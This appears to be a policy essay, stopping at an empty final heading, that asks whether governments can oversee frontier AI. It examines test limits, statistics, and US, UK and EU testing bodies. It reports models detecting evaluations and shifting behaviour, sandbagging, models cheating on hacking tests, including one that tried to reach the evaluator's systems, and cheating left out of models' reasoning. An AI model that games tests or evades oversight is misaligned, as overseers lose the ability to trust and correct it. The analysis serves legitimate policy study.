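# Can governments regulate powerful AI? The claim that it is too complex, and the case for public oversight

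## What is the claim that AI is too complex to regulate?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many different jobs, such as writing a computer program, summarising a contract or helping plan a cyberattack. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. Regulation means the legally binding rules on what such companies must and may not do, along with the inspections and penalties that enforce them. Public oversight is broader and includes all supervision of AI companies by bodies that answer to the public, such as legislatures, agencies and courts.

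Some technologists, politicians and scholars doubt that public oversight of frontier AI can work. They argue that AI is too complex, fast-moving, important or powerful for governments to regulate well, which is known as the complexity argument. It combines different kinds of objection. The claim that nobody can tell whether a model is safe, for example, is a scientific one, and it is separate from the claim that senators are ignorant. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and people who accept the same one often want opposite responses to it. The argument is easier to judge as four separate claims.

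### Nobody can tell whether a model is safe

Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do next. The Trump administration, which generally opposes AI regulation, accepts this. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* calls the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and says that technologists often cannot explain a particular output.

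Regulators have trouble knowing what an AI test result means. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a critique of AI regulation, contrasts AI tests with car crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of how speed, acceleration and the car's construction affect a crash. No such theory connects a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with how it behaves in daily use, so a regulator who relies on benchmarks risks giving the public "false assurance".

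An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field makes a harsher version of the claim in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, writing that models now understand their own situation so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The researcher expects models to seem aligned with the goals their makers intended even when they are not.

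A good theory of how models learn would do much to answer the crash-test objection, and some scientists are trying to build one. The OpenAI researcher's objection, however, becomes more serious as models improve. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that the answers will arrive too late. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

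### Governments know too little and move too slowly

The best-known statement of this claim comes from Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade and then chaired the federal National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In May 2023 he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. As Futurism reported, he added that "There's no one in the government who could get it right." He would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported that Schmidt thought governments always write restrictive rules at first, and that he preferred "an agreement among the key players" not to race to the bottom.

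Schmidt makes two claims in that interview: that outsiders know too little to regulate AI, and that insiders will hold one another back. The first may be true, but the second does not follow from it, and Schmidt has recognized the difficulty himself. In remarks that MIT Sloan published, he imagined a working group drawing up a list of proposed AI rules, then asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything.

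*Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, an October 2026 essay by the British journalist Alan Rusbridger, gives past examples of lawmakers who did not understand what they were meant to oversee. In 2006 the US senator Ted Stevens, who in effect led on internet policy, described the internet as "a series of tubes". In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive without charging its users, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it ran ads. Rusbridger also says that few British MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash, and that few British or American lawmakers had a real grasp of bulk surveillance when Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. When he asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 current MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, it named one. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the older examples are hard to dismiss.

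Not all of them support Schmidt's conclusion, though. According to Rusbridger, regulators and bank boards in 2008 understood as little as the MPs did, and almost all the expertise was inside the firms that were running out of control. This supports Schmidt's premise that outsiders lack the expertise, but it weakens his case for leaving regulation to the industry.

One version of the claim is that lawmakers know too little about AI to regulate it. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who have rarely or never used AI, including Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. One House Democrat thought it absurd that anyone but a regular user should oversee the technology. Representative Frank Pallone, another non-user, replied that nobody needs to take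 heroin to know that the law should control it. Rachel Jang makes a similar point in *We can't regulate AI*, noting that Congress didn't need to understand steam engines to require "reasonable and just" railroad fares in 1887. Jang wants regulators to look at what AI does to people rather than at its code. This works for harms that people can see, as passengers could see their fares, but a dangerous ability inside a model may stay hidden until somebody uses it. In those cases, whether lawmakers can regulate AI without understanding it depends on whether testing can find such abilities first.

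A separate worry is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which scholars call the pacing problem. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings commentary, pointed out that GPT-4 was released only four months after ChatGPT, while American regulators were working with statutes built on industrial-era assumptions.

### Nobody can restrain AI or its makers

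This claim is that governments lack the power to regulate AI, even if they have the expertise and act quickly. One form of it concerns competition. The writer Vernor Vinge argued in the early 1990s that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against human-level AIs "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In October 2026, Anna August also acknowledged in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that slowing the AI race "may not be possible".

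Another form of the claim is that companies can leave a market if they object to its rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI. Nine days later, Brookings noted, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. Whether such a threat works depends on how much the company and the market rely on each other.

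The last form of the claim is about the technology itself. A sufficiently capable system might escape everyone's control, including its maker's. If that happened, the company could not obey a government order to switch the system off.

### AI is too important to slow down

In its 2025 plan, the U.S. federal government declared that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Unlike the other three claims, this one objects to the drawbacks of regulating AI, not to whether governments could do it. In a companion piece to Jang's, Kathryn Mueller lists the drawbacks that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, expects from overly broad rules, including slower development, higher prices and a loss of national competitiveness and security.

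The phrase "at this early stage" limits the claim to a period with no stated end. AI's importance can also be a reason to regulate it, since people who want strict oversight usually want it because they too expect AI to change a great deal.

### An early account of the difficulty

In 2016, years before ChatGPT existed, the lawyer Matthew Scherer published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The article explains why AI is hard to regulate, focusing on when the law steps in.

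The way people develop AI makes it hard to apply rules before harm occurs. The work can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, with contributors scattered across countries. It can be discrete, with separate teams making components that somebody else later combines. It can also be opaque, meaning outsiders may be unable to find out how the finished system works. Nuclear plants and chemical factories were easier to regulate because they needed money, land and workers on site, so regulators knew who was creating the danger and where.

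Autonomous AI is hard to regulate through lawsuits, the main legal remedy after harm has occurred. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer tissue. It found that the supporting tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Designers want such surprises. But courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, so if a system is valuable because it does what its designers would not have thought of, a victim may have nobody to sue. And if a system does catastrophic damage, compensation comes too late to matter. Scherer also could not find a workable legal definition of AI and settled for a circular one, defining it as machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a human.

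The article still favors regulation. Scherer noticed that money was flowing to large companies (Google had bought the British laboratory DeepMind for $500 million in 2014) and reasoned that if computing power proved crucial, only governments and big corporations could build the strongest systems. This was a good guess, and regulators today know who builds frontier AI, so discreetness and diffuseness are much less of a problem at the frontier. Both problems return when a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. Opacity and autonomy are as troublesome as they were in 2016.

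Scherer proposed giving each institution the job it does best. A legislature knows little about AI but has a democratic mandate, so it would set the goals. A new agency staffed by specialists would write the safety standards and certify systems that met them. Courts would decide who pays when something goes wrong. Companies could still sell uncertified AI, but they would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The scheme depends on the agency's specialists being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

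### What follows if AI is hard to regulate

The argument that AI should not be regulated because it is hard to regulate also depends on the premise that things go better when governments leave the companies alone. People who agree that regulation is difficult disagree about that premise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which sets out a research programme for explaining how models learn, says in one sentence that some regulation will probably be necessary and that it is difficult to regulate a technology "that we cannot clearly describe".

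Schmidt concluded in 2023 that the companies should regulate themselves because governments knew too little to do it. Brookings quoted him but argued that Congress should create a new and more agile kind of agency, because two decades of self-regulation by online platforms had produced invasions of privacy and a flood of misinformation. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, would first rebuild the in-house technology office that Congress lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. Schmidt has since sounded less sure of his industry. After technology executives shared the stage at the presidential inauguration of January 2025, he told NPR's Steve Inskeep (2025) that there was a line business should not cross: "I would like our country to be run by our political leadership."

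People disagree even more about how to respond to doubts about testing. The Trump administration chose to fund more research and remove rules, although its plan left room for "prudent" state laws. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, fearing that AI will outrun "our ability to understand and control these systems", and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his appeal (Jason Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). The OpenAI researcher thinks slowing down will not be enough. If future experiments really can reveal almost nothing new about how an unconstrained model would behave, the natural conclusion is to halt development.

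People who believe AI is powerful don't always give up on regulating it. August doubts that anyone can slow the race, but sees a way to oversee AI without the industry's permission. Companies and government are also less clearly opposed than they used to be. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described company heads asking for rules in September while the president and Congress held back. The CEOs' motives are disputed.

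Since the four claims are about different things, different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell whether a model is safe | Models that pass their tests and then do harm in use, or that behave differently when they detect a test | Tests whose results predict behaviour after release, or that reliably rule out one particular danger |
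| Governments know too little and move too slowly | Agencies that cannot hire specialists and take their facts from the companies; rules that are obsolete when they take effect | Public bodies that find faults the companies missed; rules that still work several generations of models later |
| Nobody can restrain AI or its makers | Companies that defy or evade orders; development that moves abroad when one country tightens its rules | Companies that obey orders at real cost to themselves |
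| AI is too important to slow down | Benefits lost, or a lead surrendered to a rival country, because of a specific rule | Strictly regulated industries that kept innovating; accidents that set AI back further than rules would have |

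## Can tests show whether a frontier AI model is safe?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A regulator needs grounds for approving or forbidding a model, and most plans for overseeing frontier AI rely on evaluations to provide them. The strongest technical form of the complexity argument is that evaluations can't provide those grounds. If that is right, hiring better regulators would not solve the problem, because nobody yet has the knowledge they would need.

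### Why crash tests work

Every safety test uses observed behavior to predict behavior nobody has seen yet. Physics justifies that prediction for crash tests, but *Beyond Benchmarks* argues that nothing justifies it for deep learning, the training method behind frontier models, because nobody knows which features of a request cause a model to answer as it does. If a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, it may have reacted to the meaning of the request or to some accident of its wording. A refusal triggered by the wording would not protect against someone who phrases the request differently.

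Models have often passed tests by picking up patterns that go with the right answer in the test questions but not in the outside world. To see how much format affects safety scores, the Hebrew University researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They rewrote each request in 20 formats without changing its meaning, and put them all to 11 models. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. A regulator with a fixed pass mark could have passed or failed the same model depending on how the questions were formatted.

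None of the 11 models was near the frontier, so the experiment doesn't show how unstable a frontier model's score would be. The argument about causes still applies to frontier models, since nobody has a theory of them either.

One objection is that governments already regulate drugs and cars, which are uncertain too. *Beyond Benchmarks* replies that when a drug or a car does harm, scientists correct their theory and regulators correct the test, but deep learning has no theory to correct. American regulators, for example, demanded stricter drug trials after thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants.

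I think this reply overstates the need for theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and drug trials rely on statistics at least as much as on an understanding of mechanism. If a drug helps a large random sample of patients, it will probably help other patients like them. Sampling is therefore a second way to predict real-world results from a test, and it requires no causal theory, though the sample must resemble the later cases.

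Benchmark results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evaluation gap". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists some of the reasons. Models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, test questions leak into the training data, and some benchmarks reflect their designers' strategic interests. A law that depends on such scores will have the same faults. Every benchmark also involves value judgments, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) stresses, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe or toxic before measuring it.

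### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that examiners had a perfect sample. Let p be the share of uses in which a model fails dangerously. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. The examiners want to know how large p could be without making their clean result a surprise. By convention they look for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

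(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the examiners can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in no more than 0.03% of uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could still fail dangerously up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but to show with the same confidence that it is no more than one a day, the examiners would need 30 million clean trials.

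Testers would also need to recognise every failure, because overlooking half of them doubles the ceiling on the failure rate. And they would need to test only once, because an unsafe model can pass by chance. A model that fails at exactly the 3/n rate has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If a company makes 20 versions with that failure rate and puts each through an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Beyond Benchmarks* raises this problem as an objection to building better benchmarks from real conversations, because developers who keep changing a model until it passes will end up fitting it to the test.

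Statistics are still useful. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) accepts the criticism of benchmarks and proposes replacing them with a form of statistical certification. It also points out that no major regulatory framework specifies what level of risk is acceptable or how to verify mathematically that a company has met it. A ceiling of 3,000 failures a day might be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if each is a working recipe for a nerve agent. A legislature should choose the number, and examiners can then use the formula to calculate how many trials they need.

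The calculation breaks down when users attack the model. Attackers search for the rare request that works instead of drawing at random from ordinary ones, learn from each refusal, and can share what they find. People who know about a weakness that affects 0.03% of ordinary uses may then be able to exploit it nearly every time. Failures are also not independent, because everyone is using copies of the same model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output.

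### Models that recognise a test

Test results also mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". To measure it, they show the model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test. They compute a score called AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

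In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine frontier models, which scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their scores can't show a trend.

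These numbers measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Irrelevant clues also affect the measurement. In one set of ratings, about 11% of the variation came from which company's model had written the transcript.

Models also sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which it voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80%. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than earlier models had. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company examined the model's internal activity and found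 signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Suspicion appeared only in the internal activity in 6.5% of turns and only in the output in 0.8%.

Models seem to behave at least somewhat differently when they suspect they are being tested, which matters to a regulator relying on the results. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour shifted after researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse more often and deceived slightly more, an effect that akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* describes as small but consistent. Tests can also understate a model's safety, because a model that recognises a simulation may conclude that its actions there have no consequences and behave worse than it would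 in reality.

A small shift would matter little in a rough comparison between two models, but a great deal to anyone hoping to certify a failure rate of 0.03%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its makers intended) because the model so often said it suspected a test that the results would not be reliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's testing, objects that the company treated such an outcome, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, as a footnote.

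Examiners can respond by making their tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a tool that simulates the setting in which a company would use a model. It used such methods to look for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models acting as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. Two of the four could still tell the simulation from real use when asked. The result is evidence in the models' favour, but it can't rule out sabotage in a setting they would take to be real.

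### What disclosure can and cannot cure

If regulators know too little, an obvious remedy is to make companies tell them more. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks when that would work. Rost compares six ways of governing AI or similar dangers, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary promises of frontier companies, and rates each on six dimensions taken from political theory:

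- legitimacy, or whether the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them
- accountability, or whether someone can observe, question and punish those in charge
- corrigibility, or whether outsiders can correct or halt the system
- non-domination, or whether affected people can contest what is done to them
- subsidiarity, or whether decisions rest at the lowest level that can handle them
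- institutional resilience, or whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part

The ratings run from "strong" to "failing". American regulation of medical devices that use AI is rated "strained" or "failing" on only one of six dimensions, the EU's AI Act on three, the UK AI Security Institute on four and the voluntary promises on all six. The obstacles that keep outsiders from seeing what they need to see also differ from case to case.

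| What blocks the view | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps a trade secret | COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending | Yes |
| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 authorised medical devices that use AI | Partly |
| Technical committees turn legal terms such as "fairness" into standards | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Inspectors have nothing physical to count | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
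| The system reacts to being examined | The UK AI Security Institute's tests | No |
| The company sets the rules and judges its own compliance | Voluntary promises by frontier companies | No |

COMPAS is a simple statistical model that predicts reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could audit it if the law made the company that makes it hand it over. A frontier AI company could hand over everything, including the billions of numbers that make up its model and the full record of its training, and an examiner might still be unable to predict what the model would do after release. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium, but nobody has found an equivalent way to measure an AI model's abilities, which may exceed the examiner's own.

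The distinction is useful, but I doubt that disclosure does as little for frontier models as the table suggests. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's unspoken suspicions because it could look inside the model, whereas Li and colleagues could only question the leading commercial models from outside. Access to a model's internals reveals some, though not all, of the behaviour that can't be seen in its answers. Rost also says that models detect tests and adjust their behaviour, but the evidence for detection is considerably stronger than the evidence for adjustment.

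The bottom row of the table describes a different kind of problem, in which a company judges its own compliance and has no outside examiner. A government can appoint one without any advance in science.

Rost acknowledges that one person did all the rating, that there were only six cases, and that the most capable systems happened to have the weakest institutions around them. The voluntary promises may therefore have scored badly because they are voluntary, not because the models are hard to understand. The medical devices support this explanation. They are more sophisticated than sentencing software, yet their regulation shows less strain, which Rost attributes to strong legal powers and decades of practice.

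### What regulators can do with imperfect tests

The lack of a theory is a problem for the companies too. In 2026 Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, which covers an earlier model, concedes that sufficiently subtle sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, "could easily go undetected". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* says that Anthropic's judgement of how autonomously a model could work had come to depend mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

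So even if the argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* is right, it gives no reason to leave the decision to the companies. They know more about their own models than any outsider, which is a good reason to demand access, but they can't infer how a model will behave in the world from its test results any more safely than a regulator can. This doesn't show that a government would decide better, only that the missing science doesn't favour either side.

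A more practical reply is that tests are much better at finding danger than at proving safety. Examiners can show that a model is able to break into a computer network by watching it do so once, without a causal theory or a representative sample. To show that it can't, they would have to rule out every approach they did not try. Rost likewise argues that evaluations can reveal an ability but never prove its absence.

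Even a positive result needs checking, because models cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described tests in which five models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. All five sometimes broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One task was impossible because somebody had misconfigured it, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

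A model that cheats on a test appears more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing results, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. This takes time, which examiners may not have when a release is close. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, produces the opposite error. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* sensibly suggests comparing a model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless ones that need related skills. A model that does unexpectedly worse on the dangerous tasks may be sandbagging and should be examined further.

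With that checking, the reply about dangerous abilities also holds. It supports rules that restrict a model when tests find a danger, but not rules that declare it safe when they find none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A law could likewise require more protection when developers cannot rule out such a danger, so uncertainty would not be a reason to do without rules.

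Another reply is to certify companies' practices instead of their models. Nguyen and Tabassi, former AI officials of the National Security Agency and the national standards institute, and their co-author Duffy agree in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". All three would have an oversight body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, and admit openly that early results deserve only provisional confidence.

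Certifying a company's process is only a partial solution, because the company could follow every certified step and still release a dangerous model. *Beyond Benchmarks* criticises existing laws for prescribing procedures while staying vague about how to measure safety. Good procedures can still fix some faults of testing. If companies had to report how many versions they tested and how often, a regulator could at least see when a model had passed only on the twentieth attempt, perhaps by luck.

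Continuous monitoring works better because it observes real use instead of test cases that may differ from it. It also provides very large samples. A company that checked 10 million real uses in one day and found no failures could put the upper limit on the failure rate for that day's kind of use at about 3 in 10 million, provided that its checks catch failures reliably, which is hard to achieve. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans, along with outside access and stronger safeguards after release. Readable reasoning helps monitors, but they can't rely on it alone. The UK AI Security Institute found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

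Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened. That is acceptable when harms are small, visible and reversible, but it does not protect against a single catastrophe. *Beyond Benchmarks* itself cites thalidomide as a warning about relying on remedies after the harm. Monitoring does not work well for a model that anyone can download, because people can run it where nobody is watching and the company cannot recall it.

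*Beyond Benchmarks* proposes regulating uses of AI instead of models. In high-risk uses such as medical devices and border control, a person would have to oversee the AI and answer for the outcome, however well the AI had done on benchmarks. In low-risk uses such as games, a warning label would be enough. This approach suits a hospital, where the regulator knows what the AI is for, better than it suits a frontier model, where the gravest worry is often a use that nobody declared. People are also imperfect supervisors. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that the human may become a "rubber stamp" and calls for research on how to prevent it.

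Even if testing does not improve, a regulator can order a company to withdraw a system whose workings the regulator does not understand, as Rost notes. The US Food and Drug Administration already has this power over medical devices that use AI. Rost wrote in April 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute could test only the models that companies chose to share, and could not block the release of one it considered unsafe.

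## Do governments have the knowledge and speed to oversee AI companies?

Even a good test is of little use if the regulator has no staff to run it, or if the results arrive after the company has moved on to its next model. Governments can fix some of these weaknesses with money or new laws. Others come from the way people make rules, and scholars described them long before ChatGPT.

### Why rules come too early or too late

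Regulation lags behind technology partly because of procedure. Before an American agency can bind companies with a new rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, analyse the costs and prepare for lawsuits. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how these steps have piled up until agencies avoid making or updating rules at all, a problem lawyers call ossification. Some agencies issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but makes them less accountable to the public.

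AI changes a great deal while an agency is writing a rule. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, cites a Stanford estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, or increases about 28-fold over two years. Suppose a rule sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model is subject to legal duties. The threshold might cover only the few largest models when the agency proposes it, but dozens by the time it takes effect. The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act. The first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during three years of negotiation.

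Acting earlier also has a drawback, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. As an example of early ignorance, Collingridge cited a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem would be dust from untarred roads.

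Collingridge wanted governments to keep trying, and advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that favours early rules that produce information, such as a duty to report accidents. A legislature can easily repeal such a duty if it proves useless. If it works, officials learn about harms while they can still prevent more of them.

### What regulators cannot know

Dickinson thinks that even a fast legislature would write bad rules for AI, because of what economists call the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1930s and 1940s that the knowledge a central planner would need is scattered among millions of people, who have never put much of it into words. To write good rules for self-driving cars, for example, lawmakers would have to understand the sensors and software, but also how much risk people in each town accept, how they drive and what their roads are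 like. Lawmakers could get the technical facts from the industry, at the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interests. Nobody could collect all the local knowledge. A detailed rule therefore contains guesses, and Dickinson writes that the errors in it become law once it is in force.

Dickinson accepts some regulation of AI, arguing that the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and consumer protection already applies to it and that courts should adapt that law case by case. In Dickinson's view, new legislation should be "rare, modest, and general", restrictions should follow demonstrated harm, and nobody should need permission to release a new technology.

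This advice suits many of the article's own examples, such as deepfake political adverts and manipulative website design, where the right rule depends on what people value and a mistake is seldom fatal. It suits the gravest risks of frontier AI much less well. Whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent does not depend on local values, and a handful of companies hold much of the best evidence. Hayek's planner fails because the knowledge is too scattered to gather, whereas the problem with frontier models is an information asymmetry, in which the company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. A law can reduce that asymmetry by making companies hand over what they know, although the information will become outdated and the regulator will have to keep asking. Compensation after a catastrophe also comes too late to matter, as Scherer pointed out in 2016.

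Dickinson's preference for standards over rules is easier to defend. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Standards go out of date more slowly because a court or official fills in the details later, using the facts of each case. But they also leave people less sure what the law requires. Montana used a standard in place of a daytime speed limit from 1995 until 1998, when the state's highest court struck the standard down as too vague.

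Courts can also be slow to fill in the details of a law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s, punishes people who exceed their "authorized access" to a computer. Federal courts disagreed for decades over whether that included people who had permission to use a system but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for private reasons. Dickinson uses this history to warn against writing laws for one technology, but it equally shows the risk of waiting for judges to clarify them.

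In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues mainly that no country can control the development of AI worldwide, which is a claim about power more than about knowledge. He calls regulating AI's uses at home, in areas such as hiring and medical diagnosis, "broadly feasible". But he thinks mandatory safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, the uses too varied and the technology too fast-moving.

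Yet Koonin would require frontier companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open those records to a government body that could demand fixes before a problem became a crisis. Koonin warns that such duties can become "compliance theater", and also recommends public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internals what it has learned, so that later regulators will know more than today's. Dickinson relies on judges and Koonin on the government body, and neither endorses Schmidt's idea of letting the companies set their own boundaries.

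### The public bodies that examine AI

Three public bodies do most of the examining of frontier models in the United States, Britain and the EU, and they have very different powers.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) says the programme lets government scientists assess models before the companies release them.

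CAISI has also become less politically independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

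Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 and has since increased the institute's funding but given it no power over companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a new government promised in 2024 to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so a year later.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the model's maker and order the model off the market. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

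| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About $10 million a year | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | Companies grant it voluntarily | Companies grant it voluntarily | No general right to test before release |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Power to take a model off the market | None of its own | None | Yes, through the Commission |

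*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) gives the figure for CAISI and compares it with the $2.1 billion a year that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. Both numbers are plausible, since Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in its 2024 budget and the FDA's programme for human drugs costs a little over $2 billion a year.

Comparing CAISI's budget with the FDA's is less fair than it looks. The FDA must decide whether each new drug may go on sale, and it inspects drug factories, while CAISI doesn't have to approve anything. CAISI's budget also excludes what the intelligence agencies spend on testing models. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug programme, so the gap between the budgets does not show how much taxpayers would have to pay. Kornbluh's numbers do show that CAISI could not do for AI what the FDA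 does for drugs on its present budget. The British institute is a closer match because its work resembles CAISI's, and it has roughly eight times CAISI's budget in an economy about an eighth the size of America's.

### What public examiners have found

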